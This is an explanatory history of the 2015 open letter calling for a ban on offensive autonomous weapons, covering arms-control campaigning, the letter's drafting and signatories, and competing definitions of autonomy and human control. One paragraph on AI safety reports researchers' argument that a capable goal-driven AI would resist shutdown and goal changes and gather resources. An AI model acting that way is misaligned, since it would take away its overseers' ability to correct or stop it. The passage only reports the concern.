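# The 2015 open letter against offensive autonomous weapons

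## Autonomous weapons and AI safety before July 2015

The 2015 open letter against offensive autonomous weapons is a one-page appeal that researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics released on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Buenos Aires. It concerns weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) argued that starting a military AI arms race was a bad idea and asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" to prevent one.

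The letter brought together two lines of work that had been mostly separate. Arms control specialists had argued for limits on armed robots since 2009, and human rights groups had joined them in 2012. The letter's phrase "meaningful human control" came from this work. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the young nonprofit that helped organise the letter, came out of AI safety, a small field whose founders worried instead about advanced AI that humans cannot control.

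### The law of war and the forum in Geneva

Arguments about a new weapon usually start from international humanitarian law, the rules that govern conduct in war. The principle of distinction requires armed forces to tell combatants from civilians and to direct attacks only at military objectives. It also prohibits any weapon that its user cannot aim at a specific military objective. The principle of proportionality applies when an attack on a lawful target is likely to harm civilians too. Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions forbids such an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Courts judge commanders by what a reasonably well-informed person in their position could have expected, rather than by the attack's actual outcome.

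Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), the first in-depth study of the subject by a nongovernmental organisation, illustrates the rules of distinction and proportionality with one scenario each. In the first, a frightened mother runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier could understand her fear and the children's game, but a machine might register one person running towards it and two armed individuals. In the second, an autonomous aircraft finds an enemy leader in a city, with cars and perhaps a school bus passing through the street below. It would have to weigh the leader's military value, which can change as the war progresses, against the likely civilian deaths.

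Campaigners also appeal to the Martens Clause, which has appeared in treaties since 1899. In cases that no treaty covers, it protects people under the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience". Article 36 of Protocol I requires states to review new weapons for legality, and the British group that coined "meaningful human control" named itself after the article. But no treaty prohibited autonomous weapons as a class, as Human Rights Watch acknowledged, so a ban required a new treaty.

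The obvious place to negotiate a ban on autonomous weapons was the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose member states meet in Geneva. The CCW has five protocols, each on a particular weapon or hazard, and its members can add more. Campaigners' favorite precedent was the protocol against blinding laser weapons, which the members agreed in 1995, before any army had them in general use. Steve Goose, who directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch, pointed out in Communications of the ACM that the United States had opposed that ban at first but later accepted it.

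The drawback of the CCW is that its members act by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Angela Kane, the UN's disarmament chief in 2013, later wrote in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that this gave every participating state a veto. A ban adopted there would therefore need the assent of the states closest to building the weapons. In 2013, campaigners listed those states as the United States, China, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom, all CCW members.

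### Arms control, 2009 to 2015

Four academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield in September 2009: the physicist Jürgen Altmann, the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow, and the roboticist Noel Sharkey. In *Armed military robots*, Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recalled that they had been alarmed because the planning documents of all the US forces had, since the early 2000s, included armed robots that would choose their own targets, and governments were not discussing the matter with one another.

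ICRAC's founders sought broader restrictions than the 2015 open letter would. In their *Mission Statement* (2009), they asked for talks on prohibiting armed autonomous systems because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". They also wanted limits on the range and armament of remotely piloted systems, and bans on nuclear-armed unmanned systems and robot space weapons. A workshop in Berlin in autumn 2010 adopted a longer statement by majority vote, with 21 signatures. Some participants disagreed with the details and some with the underlying ethics and strategy.

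Sharkey gave the cause its technical argument. Since 2007 he had argued, first in newspapers and then in journals, that existing robots could not perceive or reason well enough to apply distinction and proportionality. According to the University of Sheffield's *Shaping international policy and stimulating international public debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the director of Human Rights Watch's arms division called this work "hugely influential" in *Losing Humanity*. Human Rights Watch had approached ICRAC in February 2012 to ask about the status of autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law. In March, Article 36 called for a ban. On 19 October, representatives of seven organisations met in New York and agreed to form a coalition. *Losing Humanity*, written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, came out on 19 November. Within days, the US Department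 of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons.

*Losing Humanity* is a legal report about protecting civilians, and its main demand is a ban on autonomous weapons before they come into general use. Human Rights Watch held that such weapons did not yet exist and cited experts who expected them within "20 to 30 years". That figure became associated with the campaign, although the report also quotes a British defence ministry estimate that autonomous swarms could be available in 2025. The report discusses human-level AI, which it calls "strong AI", as one of two technical proposals for making robots obey the law. Human Rights Watch doubted that anyone could build it soon and objected that such a machine would still lack compassion, not that people might lose control of it.

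The coalition went public in London on 23 April 2013 as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The nine organisations on its steering committee included Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, Article 36, the Nobel Women's Initiative and Pugwash, the scientists' movement against nuclear weapons. Several members had worked on the treaties against landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008), and Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for the landmine campaign, was a principal spokesperson. The Campaign's launch statement, *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), called for a treaty against the development, production and use of autonomous weapons. It argued that machines could not apply the laws of war, that nobody would be clearly accountable for their crimes, and that their spread could set off an arms race and make leaders more willing to go to war. The arms race, which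 the statement listed after the legal objections, became the AI researchers' central argument in 2015.

Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, gave governments their first formal prompt to address autonomous weapons. He was an independent expert reporting to the Human Rights Council. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) asked states to adopt national moratoria, rather than a ban, and to set up a high-level panel to work out an international policy. He argued that a technology's risks are hard to know before it is developed, but that vested interests may block controls once it exists, so he thought 2013 might be the best time to act. He also cited the writer Peter Singer, who had ranked the robotics revolution with gunpowder and nuclear bombs, a comparison that reappears in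 a different version in the 2015 letter.

About two dozen states spoke in a debate on the report in Geneva on 30 May 2013, the first time states had discussed autonomous weapons in an international forum. *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (Wareham, 2013), a record by the Campaign's coordinator, shows wide curiosity but few commitments. Pakistan supported a ban and Sierra Leone a moratorium. Only the United Kingdom said it opposed a ban. No state opposed further discussion, and Brazil and France suggested holding it under the CCW.

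That autumn ICRAC collected a statement for a ban from more than 270 engineers, roboticists and computing and AI experts, a smaller forerunner of the 2015 letter. In November 2013 the CCW's members, 117 states according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, took up the subject. They adopted the label "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and scheduled a meeting of experts for May 2014. Goose called this "lightning speed" by diplomatic standards. In *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, Sharkey (2014) declared that ICRAC had achieved the first part of its founding purpose, which had called only for a discussion.

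The second meeting, on 13–17 April 2015, drew diplomats and military experts from more than 90 countries. By Goose's account, no state said it was actively pursuing autonomous weapons, and only the United States and Israel explicitly said they were keeping the option open. A small but growing number of states wanted a ban. Most states were willing to discuss meaningful human control, which Goose took as a sign that they saw a need for some limit. But Goose was an advocate, and a state could endorse the phrase without accepting any particular limit. The members would decide by consensus on 13 November whether to continue the talks.

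### AI safety and the January letter

The people who built up AI safety as a field were thinking about machines that might one day outperform humans at most intellectual work. They feared that such a machine could be dangerous even if it was neither malicious nor a weapon. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) sets out the reasoning, drawing on earlier work by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A system that chooses whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because that would stop it from finishing. For the same reason, it will tend to gather resources and resist changes to its goals. Human preferences are very hard to write down in full, so those goals may be slightly wrong, and people may then find that they cannot correct a highly capable system.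 Some in the field also expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. A panel of AI scientists considered that idea in 2008–09 and was sceptical overall, though its members favoured more research.

FLI was then a volunteer-run organisation that aimed to reduce existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. In January 2015 it held a private conference in Puerto Rico with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and afterwards published *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the January letter. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on the dangers of advanced AI, signed it, as did the heads of leading AI laboratories. The signatories asked for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", but did not ask for a law, ban or pause. Autonomous weapons came up only in the attached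 research agenda, as one of five short-term topics in law and ethics. The agenda raised the questions of whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough for a ban and whether anyone could enforce one. Days later the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave FLI $10 million for research grants.

### The two groups in the spring of 2015

A few people were involved in both fields. Heather Roff, a member of ICRAC, spoke about autonomous weapons in Puerto Rico and commented on the research agenda. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped draft the agenda, had been in touch with Human Rights Watch since 2013. Roff and Russell both addressed the CCW meeting in April. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence also scheduled a public debate between Goose and the roboticist Ronald Arkin for its annual conference at the end of January. There was little other overlap. FLI's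 published selection of prominent signatories to the January letter includes none of ICRAC's four founders.

Both groups used the term "meaningful human control", but for different things. Article 36's *Need for meaningful human control over weapons highlighted by AI experts* defines it as human legal and moral deliberation over each individual attack. The research agenda uses it for a more general engineering problem, phrased as "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" A drone that picks its own targets but can be recalled by its operator at any moment would do well by the agenda's standard but fail Article 36's. Article 36 still welcomed the agenda as expert support for its term. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), funded by an FLI grant, later examined the concept more closely.

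Campaigners also had reason to distance themselves from talk of machines escaping human control, because they wanted diplomats to take the Campaign seriously. At the London launch, Sharkey had insisted that killer robots were computer-directed weapons, "not self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots". The gap was even wider over how soon such weapons could be built. Russell recalled in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that he could not understand why the arms control community kept to its estimate of 20 to 30 years. When he asked his colleagues in robotics how long it would take to build such a weapon, they told him "18 months, tops".

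## How the letter was drafted, launched and signed

### Russell's path from 2013 to July 2015

Russell came to the subject in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed him to ask for his support for its new campaign against killer robots. He belonged to the organization's Northern California committee. The email repeated two points from *Losing Humanity*, about the children with toy guns and the robots' lack of compassion.

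Russell has given two accounts of his reaction. In his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, he recalled suggesting a code of conduct for computer scientists, with rules such as "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans." In Zeta Alpha's 2023 interview, *Why cheap autonomous weapons shouldn't be conceived*, he remembered disagreeing more sharply. The claim that robots could not tell civilians from combatants struck him as "sort of an insult" to AI researchers, who he thought would probably solve the problem. He thought about the one-inch quadcopters he had bought his children in China for about $2.50 each. He wrote back that he did not accept the campaign's arguments but supported a ban anyway, because such weapons would become weapons of mass destruction.

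The essay places that last argument later, in Russell's preparation for the Geneva meeting of 2015. One document survives from the years between, GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), a charity evaluator's summary of his views on AI risk. Russell thought engineers could easily modify existing drones to find and kill people according to programmed criteria. He also thought a treaty might still be possible, because military thinkers were divided. He expected a race to improve and deploy AI once it existed, as with nuclear weapons. The notes do not mention cheap swarms, but this proves little, because GiveWell recorded only the main points of a conversation that was mostly about superintelligent systems.

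In April 2015 Russell addressed the CCW meeting as an AI expert. He had to explain autonomy, judge whether autonomous weapons were feasible, and weigh their advantages and drawbacks. He compared an autonomous weapon to a chess program: a person presses "start", but the program chooses the moves, in positions that nobody has seen before. He concluded that all the components already existed. He thought a weapon was in many ways easier to build than a self-driving car, because mistakes are unacceptable in a car, while an army would accept a weapon that works 80% of the time. He finished with international security because he doubted that governments that distrusted each other's morals would respond to a moral appeal.

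A member of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots who attended the talk wrote in The New Atlantis (2015) that it had badly frightened the diplomats. Russell remembers that it made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but not with the Americans and British. Cuba and Pakistan had already endorsed a ban, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015), so he had mostly pleased states that agreed with him. He and other treaty supporters in AI decided they would need "more than PowerPoint presentations" to win.

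Russell had also told the delegates that several professional associations were moving toward votes on the issue, according to Goose's article for Human Rights Watch (2015). Unlike an open letter, which individuals sign, a vote would have committed an association as a body. In 2023 Russell was still telling Zeta Alpha that serious discussions about an official position would come "fairly soon".

### Drafting and recruitment

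The fullest account of the drafting is one sentence in *Life 3.0* (2017) by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of FLI. Tegmark says he and Russell wrote the letter with feedback from colleagues at FLI. Other accounts give Russell the larger part. Communications of the ACM (2015) called him one of the primary authors, and an NPR report on the website of the broadcaster GBH (2015) credited him with the idea. Russell said in 2023 that the letter grew out of an article he had published in Nature.

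In these accounts, neither man gives a date for the first draft, identifies who wrote which passage or explains who chose the word "offensive". Neither mentions showing a draft to Article 36, although the letter's last line uses that group's term "meaningful human control". FLI knew that the term needed work. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* reported that FLI had approved $104,000 on 1 July for Roff and Article 36 to study it. The letter came out four weeks later without defining the term. It was also deliberately imprecise about autonomy. Toby Walsh, the third main organiser, told Communications of the ACM that diplomats would need room to bargain over what counts as autonomous.

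Tegmark started recruiting signatories, seeking as many "hardcore AI researchers" and roboticists as possible so that nobody could dismiss the letter as the work of pacifists. He also hoped to collect more names than the 270-plus that ICRAC had gathered for a statement in 2013. He expected professional societies to refuse to share their mailing lists for something that looked political, so he gathered researchers' names and institutions from online documents and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to find their email addresses. Within 24 hours, and for $54, he had a list of hundreds of Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a title that honours successful researchers in the field.

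Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales and the Australian research organisation NICTA, was one of those Fellows. He agreed to email the others, then worked through further lists from Mechanical Turk, organised the press conference and handled journalists' requests for the press release. FLI hosted the letter and managed the signatures. Tegmark's account suggests that Walsh joined to campaign for the letter rather than to write it.

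### The text

The letter has four paragraphs and is 437 words long by Popular Science's count. Russell and Tegmark open by defining autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". The definition includes armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet pre-defined criteria, but not remotely piloted drones for which humans make all the targeting decisions, or cruise missiles. In the opening paragraph, Russell and Tegmark also forecast that deployment will be feasible in practice, if not in law, "within years, not decades", and repeat a description of these weapons as the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms.

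The second paragraph is the longest and carries the main argument. It begins by acknowledging that there are many arguments on both sides. Replacing soldiers with machines, for example, reduces the owner's casualties but may make going to battle easier. The letter then moves past these arguments to what it calls the key question, whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. The reasoning has several steps:

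- If any major military power pushes ahead, an arms race is "virtually inevitable".
- The weapons need no costly or scarce raw materials, so all significant military powers will mass-produce them cheaply, and they will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".
- They will then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords.
- They are ideal for assassinations, destabilising nations, subduing populations and killing members of a chosen ethnic group.

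The signatories conclude that a military AI arms race would not benefit humanity. They add that AI can make battlefields safer, especially for civilians, without creating new tools for killing people.

The letter's third paragraph says that most AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons, just as most chemists and biologists have no interest in building chemical or biological ones. It adds that AI researchers do not want others to "tarnish their field" and provoke a public backlash that would reduce AI's benefits to society. It cites as precedents the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, which chemists and biologists supported, and those against space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers, which it says most physicists supported. The short final paragraph affirms AI's potential for good and asks for the ban.

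The letter leaves out nearly all of the Campaign's legal case, including distinction, proportionality and accountability. Russell later called the campaigners' focus on accidental targeting a strategic mistake. The letter also leaves out the subject that had brought FLI together, advanced AI that people cannot control.

The letter names no addressee and mentions neither the UN nor the CCW, but several reports described it as an appeal to the United Nations. *Researchers urge UN to ban autonomous weapons*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, went furthest, calling it an "open letter to the United Nations". Communications of the ACM and Elektor's *AI Experts Call for Ban on Autonomous Weapons* (2015) also said the signatories were urging the UN to act, as did a signatory in The Conversation, above a full reprint of the letter. The similar wording suggests a common source,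 perhaps the press release.

The description did fit the organisers' aims. Walsh said he wanted to "help move the UN talks along" and hoped the letter would spur the UN to get a ban in place. NPR also reported Russell as saying a treaty was in the works at the UN. That was premature, since the CCW's members had held only two rounds of discussions and had not agreed to negotiate. Because the letter had no addressee, no government or institution was obliged to reply. Russell and a smaller group of leading scientists also wrote directly to President Barack Obama and the British prime minister, David Cameron.

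### The launch and the press

FLI released the letter online on Monday 27 July 2015, a day before its formal launch. *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons* (Huddleston, 2015) had reported it by early that afternoon, New York time. Russell and Walsh presented the letter at a press conference on 28 July, at the opening of the Buenos Aires conference. The advance notice in The Conversation gave the time as 9 pm in eastern Australia (8 am in Buenos Aires) and promised a live stream. FLI's current web page is dated 9 February 2016, more than six months after the letter's release.

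Musk asked his Twitter followers to sign, and many news organisations led with him and Stephen Hawking. Some coverage strayed from the letter's text. *Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking Want to Save the World From Killer Robots* (Newcomb, 2015), an ABC News story, reported a warning that weapons "with a mind of their own" would not be beneficial for humanity. The letter says that an arms race would not be beneficial for humanity, and nothing in it concerns machines with minds. AFP's *No sci-fi joke* (2015) described the signatories as "technology chiefs" and came with a picture from the Terminator films, an association that Sharkey had tried to shake off in 2013. AFP also found a local sceptic, Ricardo Rodriguez of the University of Buenos Aires, who thought that killer military robots were still far off. Tom Simpson, an Oxford philosopher and former Royal Marine, responded on the day of the letter's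 publication with *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?*, which argued for regulation and arms control instead of a ban.

The most surprising support came from the Financial Times, which Russell described as "not exactly the peaceniks' house journal" and quoted as calling autonomous weapons "a nightmare the world has no cause to invent". *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, a defence of the letter in The Conversation against an early critic, also counted the newspaper's editorial pages among the ban's supporters. Tegmark had worried that readers would take the letter for pacifism, and endorsement from a business newspaper helped with that problem.

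The writer for Popular Science had thought that campaigners for a ban were wasting their time, but a week after the launch he called a ban inevitable. He was struck by the signatures of Yann LeCun of Facebook and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, two pioneers of deep learning who had told him in interviews that fears of an AI apocalypse were largely irrelevant and bad for the field. The text did not impress him (he found it "more Facebook post than rallying cry"), and he discounted Musk and Hawking as outsiders to AI.

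### Who signed

FLI kept two lists, one of AI and robotics researchers and one of other endorsers. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, announced that the first list included 14 current and past presidents of professional bodies in AI and robotics. Six had led AAAI, and Francesca Rossi was president of the organisation that ran the Buenos Aires conference. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015) also highlighted Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and 21 of his staff. An early copy of the lists in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* also includes Geoffrey Hinton and Peter Norvig, both then at Google, and Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft Research.

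The celebrities were on the second list: Hawking, Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Tegmark, as a physicist, and Goose were on it too. Roff also signed the letter. Unlike the January letter, it brought campaigners and FLI's circle together.

The signature totals rose for years, and people often quote them without a date. Some can now be found only in copies of the letter, such as an undated handout by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) and a later reprint, Ecohustler's *Slaughterbots*.

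| Date | AI and robotics researchers | Other endorsers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2015 | more than 1,000 | nearly 1,000 | Elektor |
| 29 July 2015 | more than 1,700 | more than 11,000 | Tegmark |
| Undated, 2015 | 2,274 | 12,904 | Portside |
| Undated, before 15 January 2016 | 2,981 | 17,190 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| 15 January 2016 | 3,037 | more than 17,000 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
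| Undated, after November 2017 | 3,462 | 18,909 | Ecohustler |
| 2022 | 4,667 | nearly 27,000 | Issues in Science and Technology |
| Undated, 2024 or later | 34,378 in total, with no breakdown | | Future of Life Institute |

In the first two days, the number of endorsers who were not researchers grew more than tenfold, while the number of researchers rose by about 70%. This fits with the organisers having emailed researchers before the launch, whereas the public heard of the letter from Musk and the news. Researchers have made up roughly 15% of signatories ever since. About two-thirds of the 4,667 researchers had signed within six months.

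The two lists of signatories are easy to confuse. Russell himself told Zeta Alpha that "tens of thousands of researchers" had signed, but by his own earlier figures that is true only of the two lists together. The Campaign's notice about the launch is also misleading. It is dated 28 July 2015 but opens with "more than 3,000" experts, a number the Campaign must have added months later.

### What the signatures are evidence of

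Volunteers for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) checked the lists of signatories in 2015 and removed joke entries such as Bill Clinton and the Terminator character Sarah Connor. FLI now describes a fuller procedure for its open letters, in which every published name goes through an email check, spam and duplicate filters, and staff review. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has also been in direct contact with the person or found a public declaration of signing. FLI does not explain there how it decides who counts as an AI or robotics researcher, although the most quoted figure depends on it.

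Even an error-free list of signatories would not show what share of the profession wanted a ban. Nobody has published how many researchers received Walsh's emails, so the response rate is unknown. People who disagreed had nothing to sign, so the data don't distinguish them from people who never opened the message. The invitations also went first to AAAI Fellows, who are more senior than the field as a whole, and some later signatories may have signed because famous people had. The list therefore cannot support the letter's claim about what "most AI researchers" want. Testing that claim requires a survey of a defined population, which other researchers later attempted.

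The list is much better evidence of what the field's leaders thought. Russell's claim that it included "almost the entire leadership" is loose, but the signatories did include fourteen presidents of professional bodies and the heads of research at several large companies. However many others had declined, a critic could no longer say that concern about autonomous weapons was confined to activists or to people who did not understand the technology.

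The signatories' own commitment is less clear. Tegmark told Motherboard that the experts building the technology "don't want anything to do with this". Russell, more cautiously, told Communications of the ACM that signatories had committed only to calling for a ban, so a researcher could in theory sign the letter and still work on AI weapons, for example to defend a country against an AI attack by a larger enemy. A promise not to do such work came only in 2018, in a separate pledge.

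## What the letter proposed to ban

The letter called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Russell and Tegmark defined "autonomous" in their first sentence but did not define "offensive" or "meaningful human control". The scope of the proposed ban depends on all three terms.

### Autonomous

The Future of Life Institute's letter describes autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention", where "engage" is the military word for attack. This shortens the definition in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09, which covers a weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention" from a human operator "once activated". The department's definition includes weapons that a human supervisor can override, as long as they need no more human input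 after activation.

The letter omits the words "once activated," "can" and "further," which appear in the US Department of Defense's definition of autonomous weapons. Taken literally, the letter's phrase "without human intervention" describes a weapon that nobody switches on, which no army wants. "Once activated" and "further" limit the department's test to what happens after a person starts the weapon. "Can" makes it a test of capability, so a gun with an automatic mode counts even while its crew keeps that mode off. The letter is also unclear about supervised weapons, which the department's definition expressly includes.

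The department also defined a second class, semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected. Their software may find, track and rank potential targets, time the shot and steer the missile, as long as a person decides what to attack. Homing missiles that lock on only after launch count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the chosen target when it switches on. The same missile could therefore fall into either class, depending on where and when its crew fires it. A 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator", but the meaning stayed the same because, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the department defines an operator as a person.

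Britain defined autonomy much more strictly. The Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011) distinguishes automated from autonomous aircraft. An automated aircraft follows pre-defined rules, and anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. An autonomous one is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and can choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. It would be self-aware in effect, and would understand its situation as well as a human does. The ministry concluded that no unmanned aircraft in service or in development qualified as autonomous. It expected companies to call more and more of their products autonomous, but wanted its own staff to call them automated as long as the machines followed rules.

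Russell's chess program has no self-awareness and follows rules from start to finish, so by the British definition it is merely automated. Yet even its programmers cannot predict its moves. Russell explained in Issues in Science and Technology that an autonomous weapon's choice of target similarly depends on what its camera records, which the person who sent it out could not know. The ministry's definition of "automated" leaves out the possibility that a machine can follow rules and still act in ways its owner cannot predict. The comparison understates the difficulty of the weapon's task, because the weapon must first identify what its camera records, whereas a chess program is given the identity of every piece.

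The British definition had political consequences. In 2016 the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, told AI researchers who wanted a ban that fully autonomous systems did not exist and that it was "too soon to ban something we simply cannot define". Russell answered him in evidence to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023), saying that Britain had in effect "defined the empty set", so its promise never to build autonomous weapons ruled out only weapons that might never exist. The campaign group Article 36 made the same complaint in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*. According to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, the ministry has since withdrawn a later publication that kept the phrase about higher-level intent. Watts also objected that other states defined autonomy differently.

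### Seven hard cases

Three weapons make the definitions easier to compare. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship. The Samsung SGR-A1 is a sentry gun on the border between the two Koreas. Walsh wrote in The Conversation that its automatic mode can identify and kill people up to four kilometres away unless they clearly raise their hands in surrender. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition that searches an area for radar signals and dives onto their source.

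The table also includes a definition from the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS. CCW delegates provisionally agreed on this definition, which covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Most entries come from applying the wording, not from official rulings. The ministry wrote its definition for unmanned aircraft only, and the table extends it to other weapons.

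| Weapon | 2015 letter | US directive, 2012 | British doctrine, 2011 | CCW text, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | Unclear | Excluded by name | No | Unclear: a pressure plate hardly "identifies" anything |
| Cruise missile sent to a chosen target | Excluded by name | No, semi-autonomous | No | No |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Autonomous, but exempt as defensive | Yes, human-supervised | No, automated | Yes |
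| SGR-A1, automatic mode | Autonomous, but perhaps not offensive | Yes | No, automated | Yes |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | No, automated | Yes |
| Remotely piloted drone | Excluded by name | No | No | No |
| Drone that loses its signal and finishes the attack alone | No, if a human chose the target | No, on the same condition | No, automated | No, on the same condition |

The letter's exclusion of cruise missiles fits poorly with its own definition of autonomous weapons. Most cruise missiles fly to a target that a person has picked, so excluding them makes sense. But engineers could build one that searches the sea for ships and attacks whichever it finds. That missile would select and engage targets without human intervention, yet the letter would still exclude it because it is a cruise missile. The Harpy searches for and attacks targets over land in much the same way.

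The hardest case to classify is a drone that loses its signal. Suppose an operator picks out a truck, jamming cuts the link, and the drone's software steers it over the last few hundred metres. Under the US directive, the drone is semi-autonomous because a human chose the target, and it must not go on to choose new targets by itself. The British ministry lists a programmed response to a lost link as an ordinary example of automation. But if the truck drives behind a building and two similar trucks come out, the software has to decide which one the operator meant. None of the definitions specifies how much of this matching a machine can do before it is selecting the target itself.

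### Offensive

The only explanation of "offensive" from an organiser came a few days after the launch. The philosopher Jai Galliott had objected that weapons of the kind the letter opposed already existed, citing Phalanx, which the Australian Navy uses. Walsh replied in The Conversation that Phalanx is a defensive weapon and that the signatories had "nothing against defensive weapons". The word is probably in the letter to exempt such weapons from the ban. A gun that stops missiles has to react faster than a person can, and navies that depended on such guns would have had a strong reason to reject a ban that covered them.

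Walsh did not explain what makes a weapon defensive. It could be the weapon's design, but the same loitering munition can attack an invading column or a neighbour's capital. It could be the mission, but most states describe their wars as self-defence. This reading would also exempt the SGR-A1, a border gun that Walsh had just cited as proof that robots can kill without human intervention. It could also be the target. Russell took this view when he wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that antimissile systems are "autonomous but not lethal", because they aim at missiles, not humans.

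Russell and Walsh therefore both exempt Phalanx, but their different reasons lead to different results for other weapons. If weapons with a defensive mission are exempt, the sentry gun may be exempt but the Harpy is not. A ban only on weapons that aim at people would cover the sentry gun and exempt the Harpy, although a Harpy striking a radar would probably also kill anyone standing next to it.

The directive that supplied the letter's definition contained a more exact formula. In it, the Department of Defense allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to protect manned bases and vehicles against attacks that were very fast or overwhelming in number, but not to select humans as targets. This allowance specifies the mission, the place and the target, and it covers Phalanx but not the SGR-A1.

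Later proposals focused on what the weapons target. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, where they considered banning only small antipersonnel weapons. Every autonomous weapon would have had to exceed a minimum weight and explosive payload. The precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which prohibited exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Inspectors can check a weapon's weight, unlike its owner's intentions. The limit would also have let the major powers keep autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell thought this was better than nothing, but he worried that states would in practice accept that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pushing for smaller weapons.

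By 2023 he was telling the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that there was "no good case for lethal anti-personnel weapons", and that larger weapons needed a separate discussion. He said that an autonomous submarine would not be used for mass killing, and that few civilians are underwater. The focus on anti-personnel weapons fitted the AI researchers' main fear, of cheap weapons that kill people in large numbers, much better than the word "offensive" had. There is also a technical reason for it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on autonomous weapons policy, pointed out that a machine can recognise a radar more accurately than it can recognise a combatant, since fighters in many modern wars wear no uniform.

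### Beyond meaningful human control

The letter's last line calls for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control." The Future of Life Institute credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Richard Moyes of Article 36. Grammatically, "beyond meaningful human control" could describe all offensive autonomous weapons, in which case it adds nothing to the ban, or only some of them, in which case the others are under meaningful control and the signatories had no objection to them.

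Whether any such weapons exist depends on what control requires. Scharre thinks a person can control a weapon by limiting its search. If a missile looks for a tank for one minute within one kilometre, the person who fires it knows roughly what it can find. Scharre compares this missile to a police dog sent after a particular suspect. If the missile searches for eight hours over 1,000 kilometres, it is more like a mad dog loose in the streets. He could not say where the limit should fall between these two cases, because the right limit for tanks in a city would be wrong for ships on the high seas. On this view, an autonomous weapon can be under meaningful control even though nobody approves its final choice of target.

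Article 36's standard requires human deliberation over each individual attack. Whether that is stricter depends on what counts as one attack. If each strike counts, a person must consider every target in turn, which rules out nearly every autonomous weapon. If a day-long operation counts as one attack, a single decision in the morning might cover a hundred strikes.

Control could also mean being able to intervene. A ship's crew can switch off a gun like Phalanx, but they may have only seconds to do so when a missile is approaching. If they do nothing, they may have approved of the gun's choice or simply been too slow. A stop button is much more useful on a weapon that circles for hours, provided the operator's link to the weapon keeps working.

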